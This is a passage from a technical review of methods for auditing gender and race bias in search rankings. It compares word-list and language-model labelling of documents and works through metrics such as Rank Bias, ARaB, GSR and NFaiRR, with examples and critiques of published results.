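Logs could help with groups other than men and women. Raj and colleagues split queries into a template and a phrase, so that "hairstyles for women over 50" becomes "hairstyles for ..." plus "women over 50". They then looked for other phrases that often fill the same templates as gender terms. In one day of logs, they found "kids", "teens" and "seniors", among others, but their examples include no terms for race. Outside researchers can rarely do this work because they lack access to the logs. Even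 this team, which included Microsoft researchers, could publish only the ratio between click rates before and after rewording (2.6), not the rates themselves.

### Query suggestions

Anyone can collect the suggestions that a search engine shows while a user types. According to *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (2026), bias in these suggestions is hard to detect because there are few for each query and their meaning often depends on context.

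In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) used a recursive method to collect more query suggestions. They entered the names of 55 German politicians into Google, first alone and then followed by each letter of the alphabet, which gives up to 270 suggestions per name. They then entered the suggestions as new queries and repeated this to a depth of eight levels, removing branches that were no longer about the politician, such as those about a town with the same name as a minister. In two days they collected 21,407 suggestions.

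Women's names led to slightly more suggestions about politics and fewer about places. Gender explained about 7 percent of the variation for politics and about 10 percent for places. Personal topics such as marriage or appearance showed no detectable difference. This is weak evidence of bias in either direction, because there were so few politicians and several other attributes were tested alongside gender.

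These suggestions can't serve as bias-sensitive queries, because a politician's name usually reveals a gender. An auditor could use the same method with a neutral starting point such as "how to become". The resulting queries still wouldn't be a neutral sample of what people want to know, because Google filters some suggestions and those it shows attract more clicks. Haak and Schaer describe a 2012 case in which the wife of a former German president took legal action over defamatory suggestions, and the publicity led even more people to search for them.

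### Participatory audits

In a participatory audit, users judge a search system by their own standards. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with 21 people recruited at a university in Glasgow. Participants compared BM25 with MonoT5, a neural re-ranker, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers chose both test queries, "famous doctor" and "Tylenol", so participants contributed concerns and judgements but no queries.

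Their concerns went beyond gender. For the query "famous doctor", one note on MonoT5's results read "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European". A word list for gender would have detected only one of these three patterns. Workshops like this could help auditors choose which groups and topics to include, and participants could also suggest the searches that worry them most.

Crowd workers are less reliable at detecting problems in a ranking. For the query "Tylenol", Rezk and colleagues had added a few words to an unrelated biography so that MonoT5 would move it from 17th place into the top five. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine, and questioned the biography only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely. The researchers' explanation is that participants trusted MonoT5 after seeing its more sensible results for "famous doctor".

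## Deciding which group a document represents

After the ranker returns its results, the auditor has to decide which group, if any, each document represents. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that a document's gender can refer to the words it uses, the person it is about or the person who wrote it. Identifying whom a document is about requires reading it, so most audits of representation instead count gendered words and assume that those words indicate whom the document is about.

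### Counting gendered words

Rekabsaz and Schedl took their 32 words per gender from earlier research on bias in word vectors. They chose words that strongly indicate a gender and accepted that the list would miss other signs of it. For each document they calculated a male and a female magnitude, a number for how strongly that gender is present, in two versions. The yes/no version is 1 if any word on the gender's list occurs and 0 if none does. The count-based version is

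$$\text{magnitude} = \sum_{w} \log n_w$$

where *n_w* is the number of times the listed word *w* occurs, and the sum covers the words that occur at least once. The logarithm limits the effect of repetition: going from two occurrences of "he" to four adds as much as going from four to eight.

Under the printed formula, a word that occurs once adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A passage with "he", "his" and "man" once each therefore has a male magnitude of zero. Single occurrences must be common in MS MARCO's short passages. The usual remedy is to add one to each count before taking the logarithm. Later papers print the same formula, so anyone comparing new scores with the published ones should check Rekabsaz and Schedl's released code to see which version produced them. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) states that the sum covers only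 words that occur, which still gives single occurrences a value of zero. *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization* (2022) subtracts the female magnitude from the male one and labels the passage by the sign of the result, so a passage with one "he" and no other gendered word is neutral.

The choice between counting words and using a yes/no rule can change which ranker looks more biased. Rekabsaz and Schedl used a measure that gives extra weight to the top results, with a cut-off of ten. The older neural ranker ConvKNRM's results leaned towards men less than BM25's when they counted words (0.066 against 0.076), but more when they used the yes/no rule (0.037 against 0.031).

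### The neutrality score

A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues extended the lists to 158 words per gender by adding first names from US birth statistics. A name qualified if at least 75 percent of the babies given it were of one gender. Names help with passages that describe a person without using a pronoun. But a name at that threshold indicates the wrong gender for one person in four, and US birth statistics are a poor guide to names from other countries.

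They also dropped the logarithm and combined the plain counts into a single neutrality score:

$$\omega(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{a} m_a \le \tau \\ 1 - \sum_{a} \left| \dfrac{m_a}{\sum_{x} m_x} - J_a \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *m_a* is the number of words in document *d* that belong to group *a*, *J_a* is the share that group would have in a balanced document, and *τ* is a threshold. For two genders, *J_a* is 0.5 for each. If a document has six female and four male words, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Each is 0.1 away from 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Four female and six male words would also give 0.8, because the score measures the size of the imbalance but not its direction.

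Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced the threshold to reduce noise and set it to 1. A document with one gendered word is therefore fully neutral, while one with two male words and no female ones scores 0, so a second pronoun can move a short passage from one end of the scale to the other.

The table applies these rules to five sets of gendered words. The first three numeric columns show the male magnitude minus the female magnitude, calculated with natural logarithms.

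| Gendered words in the passage | Yes/no | Count, as printed | Count, with one added | Neutrality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" once | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| "he" once, "his" once | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| "he" four times | 1 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0 |
| "she" six times, "he" four times | 0 | −0.41 | −0.34 | 0.8 |
| "his", "sons", "mother" and "her" once each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rules differ most on passages with one or two gendered words. Two audits of the same results could therefore reach different conclusions because they used different rules, a detail few readers would notice.

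In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), Fabris, Purpura and colleagues use a graded score that is negative for male and positive for female. In their example, a search for "electrician" returns "The man is an electrician" and then "The woman is an electrician". The second sentence has the larger absolute score, although only one word differs. The list as a whole still scores very slightly male (−0.0038), but only because the sentence about the man is ranked first. A graded scale can therefore have a small bias of its own, which an auditor can check for with pairs of sentences like these.

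Abolghasemi et al. (2024) measure how gendered terms are distributed across the whole ranked list instead of labeling each document. This addresses a different problem, which is that scoring passages individually can miss balance across the list. For example, a passage about a woman and one about a man form a balanced pair, but each has a neutrality score of 0.

### What word counts miss

The last row of the table comes from a passage that Mousavian and colleagues use to show the limits of word lists. A nine-year-old patient arrives at a clinic with "his mother", who has difficulty managing her son's hair. The patient is a boy, but the two male words offset the two female ones, so the neutrality score is 1. Counting words from a list cannot show that "his" refers to the patient, or that the mother is there because of him.

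"Male" may not be the only right label for this passage, since the mother also appears in it and is the one who speaks. An auditor checking whether women appear in the results would count her, but one checking whom the results are about would not. Word lists don't address this choice, but a human annotator or a language model needs instructions on it.

Names cause a different kind of error. One example that Mousavian and colleagues give their annotators is a sentence describing Elon Musk as a billionaire entrepreneur. It contains no pronoun, so a list would need to include "Elon" for the sentence to count as male. Another example names six computer scientists, five of them men, and the annotators are told to label it male. If all six first names were on the lists, its neutrality score would be 0.33.

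### Asking a language model for the label

Mousavian and colleagues prompted language models to label each document male, female or neutral. In the prompt, they described a neutral document as one that treats both genders equally or focuses on neither. They asked the model to consider how often gendered words occur, whether the information is balanced, and whether the opening represents the genders equally.

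They tried four versions of the prompt. The first contained only the instructions, and the second added a neutral example about Korean skincare. The third had an example for each label, such as a text on why men make great entrepreneurs for "male". The fourth asked the model to explain its reasoning, but only GPT-4o has results for this version, because the open models often failed to give the label in the required format.

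To check the labels, the researchers needed texts that people had labelled. They used Grep-BiasIR, whose matched documents have a known gender, and a new dataset, MSMGenderBias, made up of 893 MS MARCO passages that four rankers had placed in their top ten for 40 queries. Three crowd workers labelled each passage, which received the majority label, and an expert decided when all three disagreed. The final set had 636 neutral, 144 male and 113 female passages.

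The workers' guidelines said that words such as "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" do not indicate a gender, which helps keep stereotypes out of the labels. But they also said that a document with more terms for one gender than the other is likely to be gendered, and applying that rule amounts to counting words by hand. Mousavian and colleagues wrote the guidelines to match the prompt, so a model and the workers agree partly because they followed the same rules.

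### How well the labels agree with people

The table shows the best prompt for GPT-4o and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two models that did best overall. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last row, added for comparison, shows what an auditor would get by labelling everything neutral.

| Labelling method | Grep-BiasIR accuracy | Grep-BiasIR kappa | MSMGenderBias accuracy | MSMGenderBias kappa |
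|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for reasoning | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one example | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Word list (neutral or not) | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| "Neutral" every time | 0.33 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The paper's abstract reports that alignment with human labels improved by 58.77 percent for Grep-BiasIR and 18.51 percent for MSMGenderBias. These figures are the differences between the best model's kappa and the word list's, multiplied by 100 (0.8580 − 0.2703 and 0.5719 − 0.3868). The relative improvements are 217 and 48 percent.

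On Grep-BiasIR, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt had a higher kappa than the word list, but on MSMGenderBias, which consists of real search results, only four did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest kappa on MSMGenderBias with one example in the prompt (0.57), but with no examples its kappa was 0.22, well below the word list's. Picking the best of 16 results after seeing them all makes the method look better than it would be on new passages. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well do better.

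The comparison is somewhat uneven because the word list only had to separate neutral from gendered documents, while the models also had to identify the gender. An auditor could easily get three labels from a word list by checking which gender has more words in the document, but Mousavian and colleagues did not report testing this.

The word list's published accuracy and kappa are enough to work out what kind of errors it made. On Grep-BiasIR it recognised nearly all the neutral documents but missed about 64 percent of the gendered ones. On MSMGenderBias it missed about 61 percent of the passages that people had labelled male or female. The threshold is a likely cause, since a document with only one gendered word counts as neutral. An auditor could test this by setting the threshold to zero. If the list misses a similar share of gendered documents in other audits, their fairness scores are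 too high for every ranker, and real differences between rankers may be hard to see.

Language models also make enough errors to affect an audit. Even the best combination mislabelled about 165 of the 893 passages in MSMGenderBias, where male passages outnumbered female ones by only 31. The errors mostly cancel out if they fall equally on both sides, but if they favour one gender, they could remove the male lean or double it. An auditor should therefore label a few hundred passages by hand, choose the prompt on half of them and report the error rates for each gender on the other half.

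Mousavian and colleagues used the three labels to build a fairness measure called CWEx, but they used the crowd workers' labels when they compared rankers on MS MARCO.

### Stereotyped texts and the labeller's own bias

A language model that has learned to associate housework with women might label a neutral text about cleaning as female. Mousavian and colleagues looked for this effect in the 174 Grep-BiasIR documents for which the dataset's reviewers had agreed on a stereotype. The last column below is calculated from their overall results.

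| Model (best prompt) | Female stereotype (120 texts) | Male stereotype (54 texts) | All other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 63% | 76% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 56% | 63% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were about as accurate on stereotyped texts as on the rest. Qwen and Mixtral were clearly less accurate on texts with a female stereotype, by 12 and 14 percentage points. Those 120 texts belong to only about 20 queries, so a few difficult topics could explain part of the drop. GPT-4o's lower accuracy on male stereotypes than on female ones is based on seven errors in 54 texts and could easily be due to chance.

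The direction of the labeller's errors matters most in an audit, and accuracy alone doesn't show it. If the labeller marks neutral passages about chief executives as male, the audit will show a male skew that the labeller added. Such errors would not average out, because bias-sensitive queries are mostly about stereotyped topics. They would be even harder to notice if the ranker came from the same language model as the labeller, because both might make the same association. Auditors can test for these errors directly with the neutral versions in Grep-BiasIR. Any gender that a model assigns to them is an error, and the auditor can count how often it matches the stereotype.

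### Why race is harder to label

Like Rekabsaz and colleagues, Mousavian and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to race but tested it only on gender. The passage about the boy and his mother, for example, introduces him as Hispanic, but neither the word list nor the language model records that.

A word list for race would have to include "black" and "white", which usually describe something else. With a threshold of 1, a passage that mentions white wine twice would have a neutrality score of 0. Capitalization helps only when the writer capitalizes "Black" to refer to people and the auditor's software hasn't converted the text to lower case. A language model should handle these words better, since the rest of the sentence normally makes their meaning clear.

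No labelling method can recover information that the text doesn't contain. Pronouns usually reveal gender, but race appears only if the writer chooses to mention it. Kopeinik and colleagues' participants mentioned gender mainly when it departed from the stereotype. If writers treat race the same way, a passage about a white chief executive might never mention race, while one about a Black chief executive might mention it several times.

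A fairness score can rise as results become less fair if passages mention race for only some people. Suppose the top ten results describe nine white executives, without stating their race, and one Black executive, whom the text twice describes as Black. The nine passages each get a neutrality score of 1, and the tenth gets 0. Removing the only passage about a Black executive would therefore improve the ranker's fairness score.

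An auditor can avoid this by keeping "unstated" separate from "neutral". According to Mousavian and colleagues, the TREC Fair Ranking Track does something similar with gender and location, either treating unknown values as their own group or ignoring documents for which nothing is known. Using a language model to fill in unstated groups would be risky, because it would have to guess from the topic, the place or the person's name. Names are a common signal of race in audits of hiring systems, but many passages about a job don't name anyone. For well-known people, the auditor could look up how they describe themselves.

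The neutrality formula also needs a correction to handle more than two groups. Rekabsaz and colleagues say that the score always lies between 0 and 1, which is true for two groups with equal expected shares. With three equal groups, a document that mentions only one of them scores −0.33, and with four it scores −0.5. The score can also fall below 0 with two groups if their expected shares are unequal, as they would be if the auditor used population figures. Dividing the sum in the formula by its largest possible value would keep the score between 0 and 1.

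Labelling race and gender separately can also hide a gap. If half the results are about Black men and half are about white women, both attributes look balanced, but no Black woman appears. Pinney and colleagues argue more generally that gender cannot be separated from race, and they cite evidence that automatic gender recognition works less well for Black women. The TREC track measures combinations of gender and location for this kind of reason, and the FairWeb task at NTCIR, a similar evaluation series based in Japan, labels gender and origin. However, location and origin are poor substitutes for race because a Black and a white executive from Chicago would have the same label.

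## Measuring the gap between groups in a ranked list

Once every document has a male and a female magnitude, the auditor has to reduce the ranked list to one number. The obvious way is to subtract the female content of the top results from the male content. Rekabsaz and Schedl defined two such scores for their 2020 audit, one that ignores the order of the results and one that gives more weight to the top.

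### Rank Bias and Average Rank Bias

Rank Bias (RaB) is the mean male magnitude of the top *t* results minus their mean female magnitude:

$$\text{RaB}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(m_i - f_i)$$

Here *m_i* and *f_i* are the male and female magnitudes of the document at rank *i*, and *t* is the cut-off. A positive score means the results lean towards men, and a negative score means they lean towards women. Moving a passage from tenth place to first does not change RaB at a cut-off of ten.

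Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes order into account by calculating RaB at every cut-off from 1 to *t* and averaging the results:

$$\text{ARaB}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x$$

The calculation comes from research on political search. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) gave each tweet in Twitter's search results a score from −1 (Republican) to 1 (Democratic), based on the interests of the person who posted it. They averaged the scores of the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, and then averaged those averages. They based this method on average precision, a standard measure of search quality that also averages over cut-offs. Rekabsaz and Schedl applied the same calculation to male and female magnitudes.

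The invented results for "how to become ceo" show how the two scores differ. The first and third documents mention only men, the fourth mentions only women, and the second and fifth are neutral. With yes/no magnitudes, the scores are:

| Cut-off | Mean male magnitude | Mean female magnitude | RaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
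| 5 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Average (ARaB) | 0.613 | 0.090 | 0.523 |

RaB at a cut-off of five is 0.20, while ARaB is 0.523. ARaB is larger because it counts the first document in all five averages and the fifth in only one, which gives them 46 and 4 percent of the total weight. The usual logarithmic position weights are much more even, giving these documents 34 and 13 percent, and would put the gap at 0.36.

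In reverse order, the same five documents still have a RaB of 0.20, but their ARaB is −0.06, a slight lean towards women. An auditor who reports only one of the scores should therefore say which. Abolghasemi and colleagues note in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) that earlier studies of gender bias in ranking mostly used ARaB (ARB in some papers) and a score based on each document's neutrality.

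### The 2020 experiment

Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25 with six neural rankers on 1,765 gender-neutral queries, which they had shortlisted because the queries returned strongly gendered results. Four of the neural rankers use designs from 2016 to 2018 that predate BERT. The table gives the scores at a cut-off of ten.

| Ranker | RaB, word count | RaB, yes/no | ARaB, word count | ARaB, yes/no |
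|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| KNRM | 0.089 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.037 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| PACRR | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| BERT-Base | 0.096 | 0.056 | 0.102 | 0.057 |
| BERT-Large | 0.090 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 0.054 |

The word-count scores are differences between sums of logarithms, so they are hard to interpret on their own. The yes/no version of RaB is easier to interpret because it is the share of results with a male word minus the share with a female word. This difference was 3.9 percentage points for BM25 and 5.6 for BERT-Base. With ten results per query, switching from BM25 to BERT-Base therefore widened the gap by about one passage for every six queries. The change is small for any one user, but a search engine would repeat it over a very large number of searches.

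More accurate rankers were not always more biased towards men. BERT-Large found relevant passages slightly more reliably than BERT-Base but was less biased towards men. ConvKNRM was the most accurate of the four older neural rankers and had the lowest word-count ARaB in the table. Its ARaB was also lower than its RaB, so its male passages tended to rank lower in the top ten.

The paper's abstract states that neural models "significantly intensify gender bias", but Rekabsaz and Schedl report no significance test. They do report that the pattern held in all but four of 96 comparisons with BM25, which span four cut-offs, two kinds of magnitude and two scores. In their published table, however, the neural ranker's score is higher in 89 cases, equal in two and lower in five. The comparisons reuse the same queries and overlapping lists, so they are far from independent.

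A significance test would have been straightforward because all the rankers answered the same queries. The gap of 0.020 between BERT-Base and BM25 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level if the differences for individual queries had a standard deviation below about 0.43. The paper does not report this standard deviation. The result for the BERT rankers is probably real, since they exceeded BM25 in every comparison, but the smaller gaps for the older models may not be.

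### Measurements from 2025

The 2020 scores are now mainly of historical interest because search systems now use much larger models. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* reports newer scores on the same 1,765 queries for BM25, the four older neural rankers and a new ranker with 170 million parameters. The new ranker represents each word as a mixture of several "sense" vectors, so its designers can give less weight to the senses that best separate male words from female ones.

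| Ranker | Word-count RaB, 2020 | Word-count RaB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| KNRM | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| PACRR | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Backpack ranker | – | 0.064 |
| Backpack ranker, two senses halved | – | 0.053 |

BM25's score fell by 0.014 between the two papers, although the queries and the collection were the same. The 2025 team used different BM25 settings and possibly a different word list. The drop is as large as most of the gaps between rankers in 2020, so auditors should compare scores only within a paper. They should also check the sign of the scores. The 2025 paper prints RaB as female minus male, which would mean its positive scores indicate a lean towards women. The scores resemble those from 2020, so the printed formula is probably reversed.

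The new ranker's results weaken the general claim that neural models intensify bias. Without adjustment, the ranker leaned towards men about as much as BM25 (0.064 against 0.062) and was far better at finding relevant passages. Halving the weight of its two most gendered senses brought its bias score below BM25's with little loss of quality.

An auditor should report search quality next to ARaB, because a ranker that returns unrelated text can easily look unbiased. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Neural Retrieval Systems* (Seyedsalehi, 2025) tested small rankers trained in various ways to reduce bias. On the 215 queries that experts judged sensitive, a method called CODER had a word-count ARaB of 0.017, less than half the score of Seyedsalehi's own method (0.038). But CODER's mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, was 0.0014, against 0.199 for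 hers. CODER therefore almost never put a relevant passage in the top ten in this test.

All these newer scores come from models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so we can infer little from them about re-rankers built on today's large language models.

### Skew that is already in the collection

RaB and ARaB measure the results a user receives, including any skew that was already in the collection. The comparison between BERT and BM25 still holds because both searched the same passages. But nobody can tell from the scores how much of the skew the rankers added, so the other claim in Rekabsaz and Schedl's abstract, that all the models are "strongly biased toward male", is unsupported. It is also hard to call a gap of 3.9 percentage points strong without knowing what gap the collection would produce by itself.

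The scores at different cut-offs offer a clue. A ranker that pushes male passages upwards should lean most at the top of its list.

| Ranker | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| BERT-Base | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

BM25's word-count RaB barely changes across the first 30 passages, so their order adds hardly any lean. BERT-Base's results lean most in the top five. BERT-Base only reorders the 200 passages that BM25 has found, so the two rankers would have the same RaB at a cut-off of 200, and any extra lean at the top must come from BERT-Base's ordering.

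Kulshrestha and colleagues corrected for the collection by subtracting the average score of all tweets that matched the query from the ranked list's score. They attributed only the remainder to the ranking. In their data for 25 political queries, the matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and Twitter's ranking shifted this lean and sometimes reversed it. Rekabsaz and Schedl adopted the score for the ranked list but left out the subtraction, which is one of several ways to make this correction.

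### When opposite leans cancel

A second objection is that averaging over queries can hide bias. Suppose a ranker returns the five results above for "how to become ceo", with a RaB of 0.20. For "how to become a nurse" it returns a list with the same pattern but with men and women swapped, so its RaB is −0.20. The average is (0.20 − 0.20) / 2 = 0, so the ranker appears balanced even though it favored men in the results about chief executives and women in the results about nurses, a stereotype that an audit should detect. ARaB has the same problem, since 0.523 and −0.523 also average to zero.

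This happens with real results too. Seyedsalehi lists the top three passages for several neutral queries, before and after she changed a ranker so that it would ignore gender information. For "physical health effects of stress", all three original passages mention women. For "how is back pay for disability determined", all three are about a veteran called "he" or "his". The table shows the yes/no RaB of these passages at a cut-off of three.

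| Query | Original ranker | Changed ranker |
|---|---|---|
| "physical health effects of stress" | −1 | 0 |
| "how is back pay for disability determined" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0 | 0.17 |
| Average of absolute values | 1 | 0.17 |

Five of the six passages from the changed ranker have no gendered words, but its signed average is further from zero than the original ranker's. An auditor who looked only at that average would conclude that the change made the results more biased. Seyedsalehi chose these queries as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

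The last row of the table shows a simple remedy. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, studied Google and Bing news results for 57 controversial topics. They reported both the mean bias, which keeps the sign, and the mean absolute bias, which drops it before averaging. They call the two complementary, because opposite biases cannot cancel out in the mean absolute bias, but it does not show which side the results favour.

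Chance alone pushes absolute values above zero. A ranker that fills each of the top ten places with a passage about a man or a woman by tossing a coin is unbiased, and its signed average over many queries will be close to zero. But most of its lists will not split evenly, so its mean absolute RaB will be about 0.25. Neutral passages reduce this figure, but an auditor still needs to know what chance would produce before calling an absolute score high.

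The two kinds of average can rank real systems differently. Mousavian and colleagues measured the difference between male and female exposure on 20 of the 1,765 queries, using labels from crowd workers. They published the net difference for each ranker, and the absolute difference can be calculated from their combined fairness score.

| Ranker | Net difference in exposure | Mean absolute difference per query (calculated) |
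|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.035 | 0.29 |
| BERT-Large | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| MiniLM | 0.034 | 0.25 |
| TinyBERT | 0.012 | 0.29 |

For every ranker, most of the imbalance cancels out when the signed differences are averaged across queries. TinyBERT looks much fairer than BM25 by net difference, but its results for a typical query were just as lopsided. MiniLM looks about as bad as BM25 by net difference but has the smallest absolute difference of the four. BERT-Large's net difference is also smaller than BM25's, the opposite of the 2020 finding. But with only 20 queries that vary this much, each net difference has a standard error of at least 0.05, so none of the four net differences is distinguishable from zero.

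Cancellation can also make a debiasing method look more successful than it is. Seyedsalehi's method trains first on passages with little gendered language. On all 1,765 queries, its word-count ARaB was 0.006, 92 percent lower than the 0.076 of an earlier method. A separate measure of gendered language in the results fell by only 11 percent, from 1.15 to 1.03. Much of the gendered text probably remained but now leaned towards women almost as often as towards men. She had also used ARaB to order the training passages, so it was the score most likely to improve.

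### Gender Stereotype Reinforcement

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation, but it treats a list of male nurses and a list of female nurses as equally bad. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, by Fabris and colleagues, introduces a measure (GSR) of how closely the gender lean of the results follows the stereotype attached to the query. They did not present GSR as a reply to Rekabsaz and Schedl, but it solves the problem of the nurse and the chief executive. The calculation has five steps.

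1. Give every word a gender score. Word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. Fabris and colleagues used ten pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in which female and male words differ, and measured how far each word points that way. "Sister" scores 0.31 and "brother" scores −0.22. Positive means female, the reverse of RaB.
2. Score the query by averaging the scores of its words, leaving out common words such as "the".
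3. Score each document in the same way, but also leave out any word that appears in the query. Otherwise the document would agree with the query simply by repeating it.
4. Score the ranked list by averaging its documents with logarithmic position weights.
5. Plot one point per query, with the query's score on the horizontal axis and the list's score on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line. GSR is the slope of that line.

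Suppose the query about nurses scores 0.2 and its results score 0.1, while the query about chief executives scores −0.2 and its results score −0.1. The results average zero, but the slope is (0.1 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. If the ranker swapped the two queries' results, the average would still be zero, but the slope would be −0.5. GSR therefore distinguishes a ranker that follows stereotypes from one that goes against them.

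Fabris and colleagues first tested GSR on artificial search engines. They took 20 occupations dominated by one gender and wrote sentences such as "The man is an electrician" and "The woman is an electrician". An engine that returned only the stereotypical sentence had a GSR of 1.61, one that returned only the counter-stereotypical sentence had −1.61, and one that returned both had 0. They then used sentences such as "The plumber is hardworking", which contain no gendered words, and the stereotypical engine scored 0.16. A list of gendered words would match nothing in those sentences, but the word vectors associate "hardworking" with men.

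For a realistic test, Fabris and colleagues used 249 queries on a collection of about 528,000 news documents, for which human assessors had already judged relevance. A random ranker had a GSR close to zero, but a perfect ranker, which returned exactly the relevant documents, scored 0.085. Some agreement between queries and results is unavoidable, because a useful document on in vitro fertilization will contain words associated with women. They therefore compared each ranker with the perfect one.

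| Ranker | GSR | Compared with the perfect ranker |
|---|---|---|
| MatchPyramid (neural) | 0.090 | +6% |
| BM25 | 0.094 | +11% |
| DRMM (neural) | 0.11 | +28% |
| Average of FastText vectors | 0.12 | +46% |
| Average of Word2Vec vectors | 0.16 | +84% |

The last two rankers average the word vectors of the query and of each document and compare the averages, so any associations in the vectors carry over to the rankings. Removing the gender direction from the Word2Vec vectors lowered the excess from 84 to 62 percent, which suggests that most of the association is also stored in other directions. These two rankers were poor at finding relevant documents, so few search engines would rely on them alone.

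MatchPyramid was closer to the perfect ranker than BM25 was, although it usually leaned further towards men than BM25 did in the 2020 experiment. The two results come from different collections, but they would be compatible even if they came from the same one, because a ranker can return somewhat more text about men for every query without following each query's stereotype any more closely.

GSR depends on word vectors, which are sometimes wrong. "Child labor" was among the ten most female queries in the collection, partly because "labor" can also mean childbirth. Averaging the vectors also ignores negation, so a text that rejects a stereotype may score like one that repeats it. Fabris and colleagues advise against using the measure on small collections without human supervision. The choice of vectors seems to matter less, since FastText and Word2Vec scores put the rankers in nearly the same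 order.

The slope also doesn't reflect a skew that is the same for every query. If the results in the example moved by 0.3 towards men, the scores would be −0.2 for nurses and −0.4 for chief executives. Both lists would be skewed towards men, but the GSR would still be 0.5. RaB would show that shift, so an auditor needs both scores to find both kinds of skew.

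## Scoring a ranked list against a baseline or target

RaB and ARaB do not show how much bias a ranker could have avoided with the documents available to it. Later measures compare the list with an explicit reference, such as the most neutral order of those documents, a random order, or the group shares that the auditor considers fair.

### NFaiRR

In 2021, Rekabsaz and colleagues introduced a measure called FaiRR (fairness of retrieval results). It uses their neutrality score, which is 1 for a document that mentions no gender or mentions both equally, and 0 for one that mentions only men or only women. They multiply each document's neutrality by its position weight and add up the products. To make queries comparable, they divide the sum by the highest value that any ordering of a background set of documents could reach. The result is normalised FaiRR, or NFaiRR:

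$$\text{FaiRR} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \omega(d_i)\,w(i) \qquad\qquad \text{NFaiRR} = \frac{\text{FaiRR}}{\text{IFaiRR}}$$

Here *ω(d_i)* is the neutrality of the document at rank *i*, *w(i)* is the position weight and *t* is the cut-off. IFaiRR, the ideal score, is the FaiRR of the background set ranked with its most neutral documents first.

In the invented results for "how to become ceo", the documents at ranks 2 and 5 are neutral and the other three have a neutrality of 0, so FaiRR is 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. If the background set is just these five documents, the ideal order puts the two neutral ones first and scores 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NFaiRR is 1.018 / 1.631 = 0.62. If the background set contains at least five neutral documents, the ideal list is all neutral and scores 2.948, the sum of all five position weights. NFaiRR then falls to 1.018 / 2.948 = 0.35.

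The user sees the same five results whichever score is reported. The score of 0.62 measures how well the ranker ordered the documents it was given, while 0.35 measures how neutral the list is. With a small background set, a skewed list can get a perfect score. If four of five documents mention only men and the ranker puts the one neutral document first, no better order exists, so NFaiRR is 1.

Rekabsaz and colleagues used BM25's top 200 passages as the background and a cut-off of ten. For nearly every query, those 200 passages probably include at least ten neutral ones. The ideal score for those queries is then 4.544, the sum of the first ten position weights, and NFaiRR is the average neutrality of the top ten, weighted by position.

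Other researchers have used different backgrounds. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* uses the whole collection, and Mousavian and colleagues used only the candidate documents for each query. On the 215 queries that experts judged sensitive, BM25's NFaiRR was 0.786 in 2021 and 0.807 with the whole collection as the background. Mousavian and colleagues reported 0.903 for 20 of these queries. A larger background can only lower the score, so the rise to 0.807 must have another cause, probably different BM25 settings. The 0.903 could reflect the narrower background, the small sample or both. NFaiRR scores from different papers are therefore no more comparable than RaB scores.

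### The random-order baseline

An auditor who wants to know what the ranker contributed can compare its list with a random ordering of the same documents. There is no need to generate any random lists. In a random order, each document is equally likely to appear at each rank, so the expected neutrality at every rank is the mean neutrality of the set, $\bar{\omega}$. The expected FaiRR is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \bar{\omega}\,w(i) = \bar{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{t} w(i)$$

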